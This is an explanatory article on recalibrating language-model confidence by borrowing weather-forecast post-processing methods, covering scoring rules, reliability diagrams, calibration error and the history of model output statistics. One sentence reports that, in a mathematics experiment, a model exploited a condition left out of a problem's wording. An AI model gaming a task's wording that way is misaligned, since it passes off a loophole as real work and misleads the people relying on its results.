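# Recalibrating AI confidence from track records, as weather services recalibrate forecast models

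## Why raw forecasts and raw confidence need correcting

A weather forecast begins as the output of a computer model of the atmosphere. Many weather services correct that output before they issue it. They compare the model's archived output from earlier days with the weather that followed, and use the comparison to adjust today's numbers. Meteorologists call this statistical correction post-processing. It leaves the model itself unchanged. In the United States, National Weather Service forecasters start from rain probabilities that are already post-processed, as *The U.S. National Blend of Models for Statistical Postprocessing* (2017) describes.

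Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce numbers that look like probabilities. When asked how sure it is of an answer, a model may reply "90%". Like a raw weather forecast, that figure may not match how often the model is right. Anyone who wants to rely on it could try the method forecasters use, grading the model's past answers and adjusting its next "90%" to match how often such answers were correct.

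### From the atmosphere to a raw probability

A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, computes the state a short time later, and repeats the step until it reaches the day being forecast. *Model structure*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), sets out the equations. Some relate pressure, density, temperature and height at one moment, and others give the change over time in wind, surface pressure, temperature and water vapour. No computer can solve them for every point in the air, so modellers divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 9 km across in ECMWF's current system.

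Much of the weather happens at scales smaller than a forecast model's grid boxes. A typical cumulus cloud, for example, is less than a kilometre wide, so the model cannot compute it directly. Modellers instead use a formula for the average effect of such clouds, and the formula is wrong in ways that recur. The estimate of the starting conditions is also imperfect, and its errors grow as the forecast runs. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020), a review by scientists mostly at European weather services, also lists errors at the model's boundaries and inaccuracies in the numerical method.

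Part of the resulting error is random, but the rest is systematic and recurs with the same kind of weather. Only the systematic part can be estimated from past forecasts and corrected. *Evolving Systematic Errors in Precipitation Forecasts from ECMWF* (Hewson and Pillosu, 2026) compared over 10 million short-range rain forecasts with rain gauge measurements. The current model forecasts too much rain in the afternoon, and its error is smaller at night. In some types of weather the gauges caught about a quarter of the forecast amount, and in others they caught about three times the forecast amount.

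To express uncertainty, weather services run the model many times, and these runs form an ensemble. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* explains that each run starts from slightly altered data and so produces a somewhat different result. The raw probability of an event is the share of runs that predict it. If 34% of the runs give at least 2 mm of rain in 12 hours, ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* takes the chance of that much rain to be 34%.

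If 30% of the runs show rain, the chance of rain is not necessarily 30%, because the runs are not a fair sample of what the atmosphere might do next. They all come from one model, so if it makes too much afternoon rain, every run has the same fault and adding runs does not remove it. The runs also tend to resemble one another too closely, which pushes the count towards 0 or 100%. ECMWF warns that, in practice, low probabilities are often too low and high ones too high. Because the ensemble is small, the chance of rain is not quite zero even when no run shows it. ECMWF also notes that raw ensemble rainfall is an average over a box, whereas people want to know about rain at one point inside it, which is what a rain gauge measures.

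Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker, in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, checked 15-run ensembles from ECMWF and from an older American model against rainfall over the contiguous United States. For more than 5 mm in 12 hours, the raw probabilities scored worse than the local historical frequency of that much rain. Hamill and colleagues point out that this is partly due to a strict scoring method and to checking the forecasts on a finer grid than the models used. But under the same rules, a correction fitted to twenty years of past forecasts helped a lot, bringing the probabilities much closer to the observed frequencies. For 1 mm of rain, a corrected ECMWF forecast three days or more ahead was as good as a raw one a day and a half ahead. High probabilities became much rarer, and when a corrected ECMWF forecast gave one, the rain usually came.

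That study dates from 2008, but newer models still need correction, including those that contain no hand-written physics and learn to forecast from historical data alone. In *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) trained a correction on the past forecasts of one such model, ECMWF's AI system for forecasting two to six weeks ahead, and roughly doubled its skill. Learned models therefore also have systematic errors that can be identified from their past forecasts.

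### What confidence in an answer should mean

An answer to a factual question is right or wrong, just as tomorrow will be wet or dry. The model's confidence in an answer should be the probability that it is right, given the model's limited information and tendency to make mistakes. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the realistic aim, since no system can be right every time. The confidence figure may come from the text of the reply or from probabilities inside the model, but the difference does not matter yet.

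A single case cannot show whether a stated probability is accurate. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound. Checking it takes many cases. Forecasts are calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given 70% come true. UCAR's *Ensembles Lessons*, training material from an American consortium for atmospheric research, explains that when the ensemble shows a 50% chance of more than half an inch of rain, that much rain should fall on half of those occasions. Similarly, if a language model gives 200 answers at 80% confidence, about 160 should be right. If only 130 are right, the model's accuracy at that stated confidence is 65%.

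In symbols, let p be the stated probability and let y be 1 if the event happened or the answer was right, and 0 otherwise. Calibration means

P(y = 1 | p) = p

for every value of p that the forecaster uses.

Language models are mostly overconfident. When Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, the models' average confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. Newer models differ widely in how well calibrated they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's was close to calibrated in the easier of two test conditions. So a correction that suits one company's model would make another's confidence less accurate.

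The averages also hide the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists have found in people. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on difficult questions, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and underconfident on easy science questions. One of their tests gives only a person's sex and an age they have already reached, then asks the model to guess their age at death and state the chance that the guess is within a set number of years. The true chance comes from mortality tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. A simple explanation is that as questions get harder, confidence drops less than accuracy does.

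*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, damages calibration. It also reports that models assign up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

### The procedure

The correction has the same four steps in both fields.

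1. Archive the output. For every forecast or answer, keep the raw probability as the model gave it.
2. Record the outcome: whether it rained, whether the answer was right.
3. Fit a correction map, a function that turns a raw probability into a corrected one.
4. Apply the map to new cases, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

The first two steps build a track record, an archive of past forecasts or answers, each with its stated probability and known outcome. Suppose it contains 1,000 occasions when 30% of the runs showed rain, and it rained on 220 of them. The map then turns 30% into 22%. In the notation above, the map g should satisfy g(p) = P(y = 1 | p). In practice, statisticians fit one curve through all the values of p, so that each estimate also uses data from nearby values, and they often add inputs such as how much the runs differ.

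A correction map of this kind helps only if the raw output carries information. Vannitsem and colleagues note that statistical methods cannot go beyond what the input data contain. If a model gave 90% confidence to all its answers, right and wrong, the best possible map would replace every 90% with the model's average success rate. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of inaccurate estimates that still carried some information. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and then had it try them. Over the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Yet a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly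 chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The estimates were far too high overall but ranked the problems fairly well, and a correction map can change the overall level.

Recalibration happens outside the model. Retraining, by contrast, changes the model's internal parameters, and with them its answers as well as its confidence. Retraining requires access to the model, which outside users of a commercial system usually lack, whereas anyone who can save and grade the model's answers can fit a recalibration map. The map does not correct wrong answers. Guan and colleagues likewise describe their correction for weather forecasts as a supplement to better models, not a replacement for them.

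A third option, easily confused with the other two, is to change the question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asked the model for its confidence. Calibration improved by up to 26% without retraining. Because the wording of the question affects the raw confidence, a map fitted to confidence from one wording may not fit confidence from another.

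### Three conditions

The procedure works for weather because somebody observes the outcomes, because similar cases recur in large numbers, and because the errors stay stable long enough to learn. The limits that NOAA's *What is MOS?* lists for model output statistics, the classic regression method for correcting forecasts, match these closely: it needs a historical record of observations, it cannot use short samples, and a changed model means new equations fitted to a new sample. (NOAA is the American government's weather and ocean agency.)

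Observation is the easiest of the three for weather, because forecasters can check most forecasts against instrument readings within days, whether or not anyone acted on them. But the rainfall data that Hamill and colleagues used are probably less accurate in the mountainous West, where gauges are sparse.

The rarer the event, the more past cases the correction needs. Hamill and colleagues had twenty autumns of weekly forecasts, which gave them 266 past cases for any one place. That was too few for heavy rain, and their map of probabilities showed patches that the weather did not justify, including a spot with a near-zero chance in western Nebraska. The patches smoothed out when they added the records of ten other places with a similar climate. Corrections based on thirty days of past forecasts did almost as well as those based on twenty years for light rain, but much worse for heavy rain.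 ECMWF's present rainfall correction sorts forecasts into about 1,400 types of weather and requires roughly 2,000 past cases for each, according to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026*.

Recalibration assumes that a model's errors stay stable, and Vannitsem and colleagues note that model upgrades often threaten this stability. ECMWF upgrades its model about once a year. The upgrade of May 2026 changed how the model handles rain from convection, the rising of warm, moist air. The forecasts improved, but the meaning of one of the main inputs to the rainfall correction changed, so ECMWF had to rebuild the correction.

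The method's usefulness for AI confidence depends on how far each condition holds for language models, and the mathematics experiment hints at the difficulties. An open problem has no known answer to check the model's confidence against. Khaitan and colleagues had to discard 13 of their 100 problems because eight already had solutions, three posed no clear true-or-false question, and in two the model exploited the omission of a condition from the wording. Of the remaining 87, computer-checked proofs confirmed the nine that the model solved, and 75 were still open after its attempt. Most questions people ask a chatbot also lack an answer key, unlike exam questions.

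The numbers are small as well. This is the track record of the 87 problems:

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

A correction map read straight off the last column would change 82.5% to 37.5% based on eight problems, and 90% to zero based on one. More questions would help if they were similar in the relevant way. Meteorologists can sort rain forecasts by type of weather, using quantities that the model itself computes. The hard-easy effect suggests that questions need sorting by difficulty, but Michael and colleagues point out that the usual ways of rating difficulty depend on the judgement of a person or another model.

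Developers replace language models often, and a new model's errors need not resemble those of the old one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that newer models are not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A weather service can handle an upgrade by running the new model on past dates, which takes a great deal of computing. Asking a new language model old questions takes far less, but the answers may by then be in its training data.

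## How a record of probabilities is scored

Anyone who wants to correct a model's probabilities needs scores to measure how far off they are and, later, to check whether the correction helped. The most important scores, called proper scoring rules, began in meteorology as a way to summarise how well probability forecasts had done, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

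This section uses one invented record for all its examples. In it, a language model answered 1,000 questions and stated one of two confidence levels each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 432 | 72% |
| 60% | 400 | 216 | 54% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 648 | 64.8% |

The base rate is the overall share of right answers, here 64.8%. Its counterpart in weather forecasting is climatology, the long-run frequency of an event such as rain in a given place and season.

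### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The example gives two points, one at 90% stated and 72% observed, the other at 60% stated and 54% observed. Both are below the diagonal. The gap is wider at the higher confidence level because stated confidence rises by 30 percentage points between the two groups, while accuracy rises by only 18.

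A reader of the diagram also needs to know how many cases each point represents. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, the point at 90% would represent a single problem. When probabilities take many different values, each value may occur only once. The usual remedy is to sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point per bin, but the curve then depends on where the bins begin and end. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) instead sets the bins from the data. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes, and each step acts as a bin. The paper plots these curves for four sets of day-ahead solar flare forecasts. The curves for the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin fell below the diagonal, which means flares occurred less often than forecast.

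### The Brier score and skill

Comparing forecasters takes a number as well as a picture. The best-known one comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page article by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In its present form it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

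Here N is the number of cases, and the sum runs over all of them. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The example record scores (432 × 0.01 + 168 × 0.81 + 216 × 0.16 + 184 × 0.36) / 1,000 = 0.2412. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

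Brier's original formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are double today's. The article works through ten actual rain forecasts, which score 0.19 on the original scale, or 0.095 on today's. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which scores 0.42, or 0.21 on today's scale.

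A skill score turns this kind of comparison into a single figure:

skill = 1 − B / B_ref

where B is the forecaster's Brier score and B_ref is the score of a simple reference, usually climatology. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts no better than the reference have a skill of 0. Brier's ten forecasts have a skill of about 0.55. For the 1,000 answers, the reference is a constant 64.8%, which scores 0.2281, so the skill is 1 − 0.2412/0.2281 = −0.057. A user would have done better to ignore the model's stated confidence and write 64.8% beside every answer.

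The comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because nobody knows the base rate until the outcomes are in. Brier allowed for this by also scoring a constant forecast of 20%, a figure a forecaster might have taken from climate records. It scored 0.44 on the original scale, slightly worse than a constant 30%.

### Why a score must be proper

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs. Meteorologists call such misreporting hedging, and some scores that look reasonable encourage it.

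Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and her employer scores her by the distance between her stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), where lower is better. If she states p, her expected score is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is 0.7 − 0.4p. Stating 70% gives 0.42, but stating 100% gives 0.30. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a forecaster scored this way always gets her best expected score by stating 0 or 100%, unless she believes the chance is exactly 50%. With squared distance, her expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals (p − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is lowest at p = 0.7, her actual belief.

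A score is proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better by reporting anything other than their true belief. It is strictly proper if they would expect to do worse by reporting anything else (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The Brier score is strictly proper, but a skill score based on it may not be. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that, except in very large samples, a skill score loses this property if its base rate is taken from the same cases being tested.

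Propriety also matters when a regression equation does the recalibrating, because whoever fits the correction map chooses the numbers that minimise some score. On the example record, minimising plain distance would change both 90% and 60% to 100%, since more than half the answers in each group were right. Minimising the Brier score would change 90% to 72% and 60% to 54%.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

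A poor Brier score can mean that the probabilities are too high or too low, that they fail to separate likely events from unlikely ones, or that the events are hard to predict. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to distinguish these causes.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. For group k, let p_k be the stated probability, q_k the observed frequency and w_k the group's share of all cases, and let ȳ be the base rate. Within the group, a fraction q_k of the cases has the squared error (p_k − 1)² and the rest have p_k². Their average is

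(p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k)

The left-hand term is the squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The right-hand term is scatter that remains even if the stated probability is exactly right. By the law of total variance, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses for this step, the average scatter within groups equals the variance of all the outcomes minus the variance between groups. Substituting that gives

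Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

or, in words, reliability − resolution + uncertainty. For the example record:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.72)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.54)² | 0.0209 |
| Resolution | 0.6 × (0.72 − 0.648)² + 0.4 × (0.54 − 0.648)² | 0.0078 |
| Uncertainty | 0.648 × 0.352 | 0.2281 |
| Brier score | 0.0209 − 0.0078 + 0.2281 | 0.2412 |

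Despite the name "reliability", a high value is bad. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the reliability term as the amount by which recalibration could lower the Brier score. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of its group, so that 90% becomes 72% and 60% becomes 54%, lowers the score from 0.2412 to 0.2203, a difference of 0.0209. Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated probabilities' score is lower than the base rate's, here 0.2281 − 0.2203 = 0.0078.

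Recalibration would raise the model's skill from −0.057 to +0.034. It could not raise skill further, because the model's two confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. Zhu and Ebert give the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Even the gain in reliability is slightly optimistic, because the 72% and 54% are tested on the same answers they were calculated from. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a decomposition computed from a finite archive overstates how good a score recalibration can achieve.

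Suppose the model had stated 64.8% for every answer. Exactly 64.8% of those answers were right, so its reliability term is zero and it is perfectly calibrated. Its resolution is also zero, so a user couldn't tell which answers to check. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated in the same way, but doesn't help anyone choose a dry day. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) remarks that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if resolution isn't required.

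Two forecasters who predict rain for the same days have the same uncertainty term, so it drops out when their scores are compared. For a language model, the outcome is whether its own answer was right, so the term changes with the model's accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) therefore treats the term as comparable only within one model and one set of questions. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0475. One that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.24.

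ConfidenceBench ranks models by Brier score. Its questions have four options, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a guesser who always says 25% and scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. That alone does not prove them miscalibrated, since the calibrated 60% model would also have done worse. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was clearly miscalibrated. It scored 0.367, and because the uncertainty term cannot exceed 0.25, its reliability term must have been at least 0.117, more than five times that of the example record.

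### Log loss and forecasts of amounts

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For an answer given with confidence p, the loss is −ln p if the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. Log loss too is strictly proper, and meteorologists also call it the ignorance score.

The log loss differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A wrong answer has a log loss of 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. At 100% the log loss is infinite, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1 for a single case. The two scores can therefore rank two imperfect forecasters differently. The example record has a log loss of 0.711, which is worse than the 0.693 of someone who always says 50%, but its Brier score is better, at 0.2412 against 0.25. Dimitriadis and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in the solar flare forecasts they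 studied. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite log loss, because at least one forecast made with complete certainty was wrong.

Whether the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for false certainty is a fault depends on how serious one considers that error. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, found it unacceptable to treat calling an extremely improbable event impossible as an unforgivable sin. The question matters in practice for language models because they often state 100% confidence. Evaluators usually avoid infinite scores by capping the probabilities. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, keeps probabilities between 0.000001 and 0.999999. A wrong answer given at 100%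 then receives a penalty of 13.8, a figure determined entirely by the cap.

Many weather forecasts concern amounts, such as temperature, for which a forecaster can give a whole distribution of probabilities. The usual score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower, and let y now stand for the observed temperature. Then

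CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the temperature was in fact x or lower, and 0 if not. At each x, the quantity inside the integral is the Brier score for the yes-or-no event "x or lower", and the integral adds these up over every possible x. For an ensemble, the same score equals the average distance between the runs and the observation, minus half the average distance between pairs of runs, counting each run's zero distance from itself. If three runs give 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the thermometer shows 21, the CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 degrees. Without the subtraction, the best strategy would be to put every run on the same central value, however uncertain the weather.

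Siegert applies the score to 27 years of forecasts of average European summer temperature, each from an ensemble of 24 runs. After a constant warm bias was removed, the ensemble's CRPS was 0.138 degrees, more than a third lower than climatology's 0.22. But European summers were getting warmer, and a simple formula based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18, which the ensemble improved on by less than a quarter. A weak reference makes any forecaster look skilful, and Siegert argues for using the best forecast that would have been available without the model as the reference.

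A weather warning depends on a yes-or-no event: whether an amount, such as wind speed, exceeds a threshold. The German weather service needs the probability that wind gusts will exceed each of eight speeds between 25 and 75 knots. In *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024) therefore judge correction methods at 170 German weather stations by the reliability and resolution of these probabilities, among other measures.

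### Expected calibration error

Researchers who study language models most often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that were right, and conf_b is their average confidence. ECE resembles the reliability term but uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) points out. In the example record, ECE is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.132, which means that the stated confidence is on average about 13 points away from the accuracy of its group. ECE is easy to understand, but it has serious faults as a measure of quality.

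The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and 70% to the other half, and is right 80% of the time in both. With a bin for each half, the ECE is 0.10. With one bin for both, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out and the ECE is zero. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a milder case from a real model, whose ECE rose from 0.133 with five bins to 0.156 with 20. The raw confidences and two corrected versions ranked in the same order at every bin count, so comparing ECEs computed with the same binning rule may be safer than relying on the absolute figures. The problem is worse for language models because they use few distinct confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam,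 differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly stated values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move many answers at once.

ECE is also too high in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 70% confidence. The expected number of right answers is 14, but chance will often make it 12 or 16, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error. The average gap is about 8 percentage points with 20 answers and about 0.8 with 2,000. Narrower bins make this bias worse because each holds fewer answers. Afrin and Shihab, whose test sets contain only 24 items, use four bins and interpret the results only in aggregate.

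ECE's most serious fault is that it does not measure resolution. A model that assigned 64.8% confidence to all 1,000 answers would have an ECE of zero and would seem far better than the model in the example. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence signals on 842 questions, about 28% of which were answered correctly. Calibrated stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near that base rate, and in nine of ten test conditions it never rose above 50%. A signal based on agreement among the model's answers had a worse ECE but twice the resolution and the best Brier score. Someone choosing by ECE would have picked the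 less informative signal.

Several methods reduce the dependence on bins. Smoothed ECE replaces them with a moving average. At each confidence level, it compares confidence with accuracy over all the answers, giving nearby answers more weight than distant ones. Answers then can't jump from one bin to the next, which is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues add smoothed diagrams to their ordinary ECE. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the bins but adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The isotonic steps of Dimitriadis and colleagues also yield a miscalibration term without a choice of bins. None of these methods takes account of resolution, so a forecaster who always gives the base rate still gets a calibration error near zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore treat the Brier score and log loss as their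 main results and ECE as secondary.

### Ranking without calibration

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The curve plots hit rate against false alarm rate for every possible confidence cut-off. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than random ranking.

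In the example record, a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer has the right answer at 90% and the wrong one at 60% about 35% of the time. Both answers have the same probability about 49% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.348 + 0.246, or about 0.595. The estimates in the mathematics experiment had an AUROC of about 0.71.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. The model's AUROC would still be 0.595 if it had said 72% and 54%, or even 2% and 1%, which would be absurdly underconfident. Afrin and Shihab state that any strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged. So a high AUROC is no evidence that the model is right 90% of the time when it says 90%, and an unchanged AUROC after recalibration does not mean that the recalibration failed. AUROC is useful to check before fitting a strictly increasing correction map, because it measures the ordering,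 which such a map cannot improve.

### Scoring the choice to answer or abstain

A user who gets an answer has to decide whether to rely on it. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) derive the Behavioral Alignment Score from that decision.

They give each user a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer is worth 1 to the user, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). That cost is 1 for a user with t = 0.5, 9 for t = 0.9 and 99 for t = 0.99. If the answer is right with probability p, relying on it has an expected value of

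p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The threshold is therefore the confidence that the user requires. Since the user does not know p, they go by the model's stated confidence s, accepting the answer if s is at least t and doing without it otherwise.

Different users have different thresholds, so the score averages over all values of t from 0 to 1, with equal weight. Users with t above s abstain and contribute nothing, which leaves an integral from 0 to s. For a right answer, it is the integral of 1, which is s. For a wrong answer, it is the integral of −t/(1 − t), which is s + ln(1 − s). The result for a single answer is

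U = s, if the answer is right
U = s + ln(1 − s), if the answer is wrong

and the Behavioral Alignment Score is the average of U over all answers. Higher is better. The maximum is 1, and there is no minimum.

The score U is proper, meaning that its expected value is highest when the stated probability s equals the probability p that the answer is right. The expected value is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its derivative with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum. (If p is exactly 1, the expected score keeps rising as s approaches 1.) The example record scores 0.225. Stating 64.8% for every answer would score 0.280, and stating the observed frequencies of 72% and 54% would score 0.291.

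Log loss and the Behavioral Alignment Score both contain the term ln(1 − s) for wrong answers, but they treat right answers given with low confidence differently. The log loss penalty for these, −ln s, grows without limit as s approaches zero, whereas under the Behavioral Alignment Score a user who ignores a right answer loses at most its value of 1. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers, one right and one wrong. A model that states 99.9% for both has the same log loss (3.45) and Brier score (0.50) as one that states 0.1% for both, but their Behavioral Alignment Scores are −2.45 and 0.0005, respectively.

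Dimitriadis and colleagues use the result that every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses of users with different thresholds. The three scores differ in their weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights a threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is large near both 0 and 1. The Behavioral Alignment Score can be written in the same form with a weight proportional to 1/(1 − t), which is large only near 1, so it is an ordinary proper score that gives extra weight to the most cautious users.

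That emphasis suits medicine or law, where a confident error can do far more harm than a missing answer, but it suits a brainstorming tool less well. The even spread of thresholds is a convention too, and Wu and colleagues offer versions with other weights, such as 3t² for safety-critical uses. In their tests the score tracked log loss closely, because the models erred mostly towards overconfidence. Like log loss, it gives an infinite penalty to a wrong answer at "100%" unless confidence is capped, so the penalty depends on the cap. Wu and colleagues cap s at 0.9999, which gives such an answer a score of about −8.2. With Afrin and Shihab's cap of one in a million, it would score −12.8.

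A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average loss at each decision threshold, so users who know their own threshold can look up the loss there instead of relying on an average over all thresholds. The area under the curve is the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) draws these curves for next-day thunderstorm forecasts and marks two decision thresholds, 9.5% and 29.5%. A forecaster whose curve is lower at every threshold is better under every proper score, but if the curves cross, the better choice depends on the user's threshold.

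## Regressing observed weather on model output

The US National Weather Service has used model output statistics (MOS) to correct its forecast models since the late 1960s. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry, who developed the method there, described it in a 1972 paper. They defined it as a statistical relationship between the weather to be forecast (the predictand) and "variables forecast by a numerical model" (the predictors), a definition NOAA still quotes. The relationship is an equation fitted to past cases, which the service applies to each new model run.

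In the 1960s, MOS equations had to translate model output into local weather as well as correct the model's systematic errors. The main American model had grid points 381 km apart and forecast pressure patterns, winds and humidity in the upper air. Forecasts of temperature near the ground were missing or very inaccurate, according to *The Early Years* (Dallavalle, 2015). The model could predict rain, but a single run did not give the probability of rain.

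### Building an equation

The developers first defined exactly what each equation should predict. For rain, it was whether a station would record at least 0.01 inch (about a quarter of a millimetre) in a given 12-hour period. Wind direction was harder, because winds from 350 degrees and 10 degrees are both nearly northerly, but their average, 180 degrees, is a southerly wind. The developers therefore predicted the east–west and north–south components separately and calculated the direction from them. Speed needed its own equation, because the speed computed from the two predicted components was too low on average.

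The developers then built an archive by saving the model's output on magnetic tape, interpolating it to the locations of weather stations, and matching it with the stations' reports. The reports also needed checking, because some gave no amount when rain had fallen.

The archive held far more possible predictors than one equation could use. Dallavalle's *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service* describes how a program chose among them by forward selection. The program tried each variable alone and kept the one that explained the most variation in the observed weather. Then it tried each remaining variable alongside the first and kept the one that added the most. It repeated this until the equation reached a set length or no remaining variable added enough. Glahn advised against using a significance test to decide when to stop, because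 weather data violate many of the assumptions behind such tests. The set lengths, 12 terms for rain and 10 for temperature, came from trials instead.

The first operational rain equations, from 1969, used forecasts of moisture, rainfall and pressure, together with a report of whether it had rained in the previous 12 hours. The developers had also included long-run frequencies of rain as candidate predictors, but according to Glahn in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, the program selected none of them for the first six-hour period. The moisture forecast for those hours was more informative than a long-run average.

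The finished equation has the form

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + a_kX_k

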